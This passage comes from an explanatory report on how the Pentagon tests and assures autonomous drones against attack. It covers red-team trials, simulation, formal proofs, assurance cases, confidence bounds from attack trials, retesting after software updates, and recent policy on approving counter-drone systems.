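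The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Michael Gilmore headed at the time of the 2014 review, has also shrunk. It evaluates major weapons under realistic conditions, and the directive relies on it to approve their test plans and to decide what further testing an altered weapon needs. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. A smaller staff could still do this work well for a few weapons, but the Pentagon wants many more autonomous systems.

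### Four kinds of evidence

In a red-team trial, skilled people attack the real machine and change their approach when an attack fails. A single success proves that a vulnerability exists, and often shows how to repair it. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the red team that could not break into the rebuilt HACMS quadcopter in six weeks might have succeeded with more time or a different specialist.

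Simulation is much cheaper, so testers can run thousands of attacks in varied weather and terrain, but it can reveal only effects the programmers included. A simulator that models the satellite receiver's errors only as slight noise will never show an attacker leading the drone off course. Testers should therefore repeat a sample of the simulated attacks on the real machine. If the drone drifts 40 metres in the simulator and 200 in the air, they should give the other simulated results little weight until they can explain the difference. The Norwegian vehicle that lurched after its defensive agents had trained in simulation is a mild example of such a mismatch.

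A formal proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. However, it suits only a small program with an exact specification, such as a kernel or a runtime monitor. Engineers usually cannot write an exact specification for a task such as "recognise a tank".

None of these methods covers a whole machine, so engineers combine them in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement. The argument links each claim to the evidence for it, so a reviewer can find the weak points.

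### What 300 attack trials can show

Suppose testers make 300 separate attempts to force the reconnaissance drone out of its permitted corridor, and the drone stays inside every time. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes at all would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

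The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attacks would succeed. After $n$ trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so they would need about 3,000 such trials to support the earlier tolerance of one flight in 1,000. If one of the 300 attacks succeeded, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the enemy's attacks will resemble them. Testers who play the same recorded signal 300 times to software that always responds the same way learn little more than they would from playing it once. If all 300 trials test jamming, they provide no evidence about a poisoned classifier.

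A mixed set of trials has a less obvious weakness. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 attempts at each of ten types of attack. The limit of 1 per cent applies to an enemy who picks a type at random, but a real enemy will use whichever works best. For any one type, 30 trials without a failure give a limit of only

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident about all ten types at once, the testers would have to accept a limit of about 16 per cent for each. The working definition asks about the most damaging attack available to the stated adversary, so these larger figures are the relevant ones. Getting each type separately below 1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials in total, and an eleventh type would still be untested.

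The formula also doesn't apply to a red team that learns from each attempt, because its attempts are not independent. It is usually better to let the team search freely, repair the flaws it finds, and then run the fixed series of trials to estimate a rate.

### An assurance case for the drone

The main claim in an assurance case for this drone could be that, during a 30-minute flight, an enemy who can jam and spoof radio signals but has never had access to the software has at most one chance in 1,000 of driving it out of its corridor. Four supporting claims might look like this:

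| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor keeps the estimated position inside the corridor | A formal proof and flight tests | A processor fault, or wind stronger than the engineers assumed |
| The error in the estimated position stays within the safety margin | Spoofing trials, with simulation for other terrain | A type of spoofing that nobody tried |
| An intruder in the camera software cannot change the monitor | The kernel's proof and a red-team trial | A mistake in the access policy |
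| The drone runs the software that the engineers tested | Signatures and secure start-up | A dishonest supplier or a stolen signing key |

If any one of these claims were false, the drone might leave the corridor. To keep the total risk within one in 1,000, the engineers could allow each claim a quarter of that risk, or one in 4,000. Supporting a single claim by trials alone would then take about 12,000 trials without a failure. This is the practical reason to use proofs where possible. However, a proof does not give a failure rate, and somebody still has to judge how likely its assumptions are to be wrong.

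A good assurance case also records its assumptions about the adversary and names someone to watch for changes in them. For example, a case may assume that the enemy has not studied the drone's software. If intelligence officers learn that the enemy has captured a drone and done so, the argument no longer supports the claim, even though every test result is still correct.

Assurance cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, the equivalent document for accident risks. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who compiled it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and left many hazards unresolved. People who write a case to obtain approval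 tend to look for evidence that supports it. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the machine is insecure, and to require answers to its objections before the review.

### Retesting after every update

A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked, so the directive requires testers to check that changes to a weapon's software have not weakened its critical safety features, using automated tools and simulation whenever feasible. A new operating state, such as an additional mode of flight, needs its own tests. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need operational testing again.

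If each of the 300 trials lasts 20 minutes, the series takes 100 hours, or more than 12 eight-hour working days. An army that updated the drone every week would never finish the series on one version before the next replaced it. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends*, David Barnett of the software supplier RTI describes a demand for updates within months, weeks or even a day. Scott Sanders of the vehicle company Forterra acknowledges in the same article that nobody can test AI exhaustively, because data changes and adversaries adapt. Both men sell to the Pentagon, but their accounts are consistent with this calculation.

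Skipping the tests is dangerous because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile "could be catastrophic", according to the 2018 audit, while one to an email system is inconvenient. Engineers can save time by working out which claims in the assurance case an update affects. After a change to the isolated camera software, they could repeat only the red-team trial on the isolation and keep the spoofing results. A change to the position filter undermines the second claim, so they would have to repeat all the spoofing trials.

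AI adds to the number of changes. The Pentagon's software instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, treats AI-generated code as unverified. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, this code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The rule is sound, but reviewers with more code than they can read may start approving it without checking it, as operators do when they get too many alarms.

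In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", by which he presumably meant AI that does not behave quite as intended. Auditors at the GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025, and *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) presents them as a way to get weapons to troops faster. Testing early, while repairs are still cheap, can help weapons reach troops sooner and behave as intended.

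The pressure is greatest for defences against drones. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on speeding up their approval, and the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must reuse test results from other parts of the government, and can grant interim approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk. Bases remain exposed to attack while they wait for a working defence, and in March a drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba.

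The version of the memo in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* requires only one safety review for a weapon in a given configuration and role, and allows the services to carry out another only if a "material change" has introduced a new danger. A software update alters the configuration, so officials could probably justify a new review. But if the enemy invents a new way to trigger false alarms, the defence itself has not changed, even though its old test results no longer describe the attacks it will face. The directive handles this better because its rule on new enemy countermeasures can require another senior review, but many counter-drone weapons are supervised defences that do not need that review. If each interim approval had an expiry date, and ended early when the enemy changed its methods, commanders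 could use a defence now without relying indefinitely on old tests.
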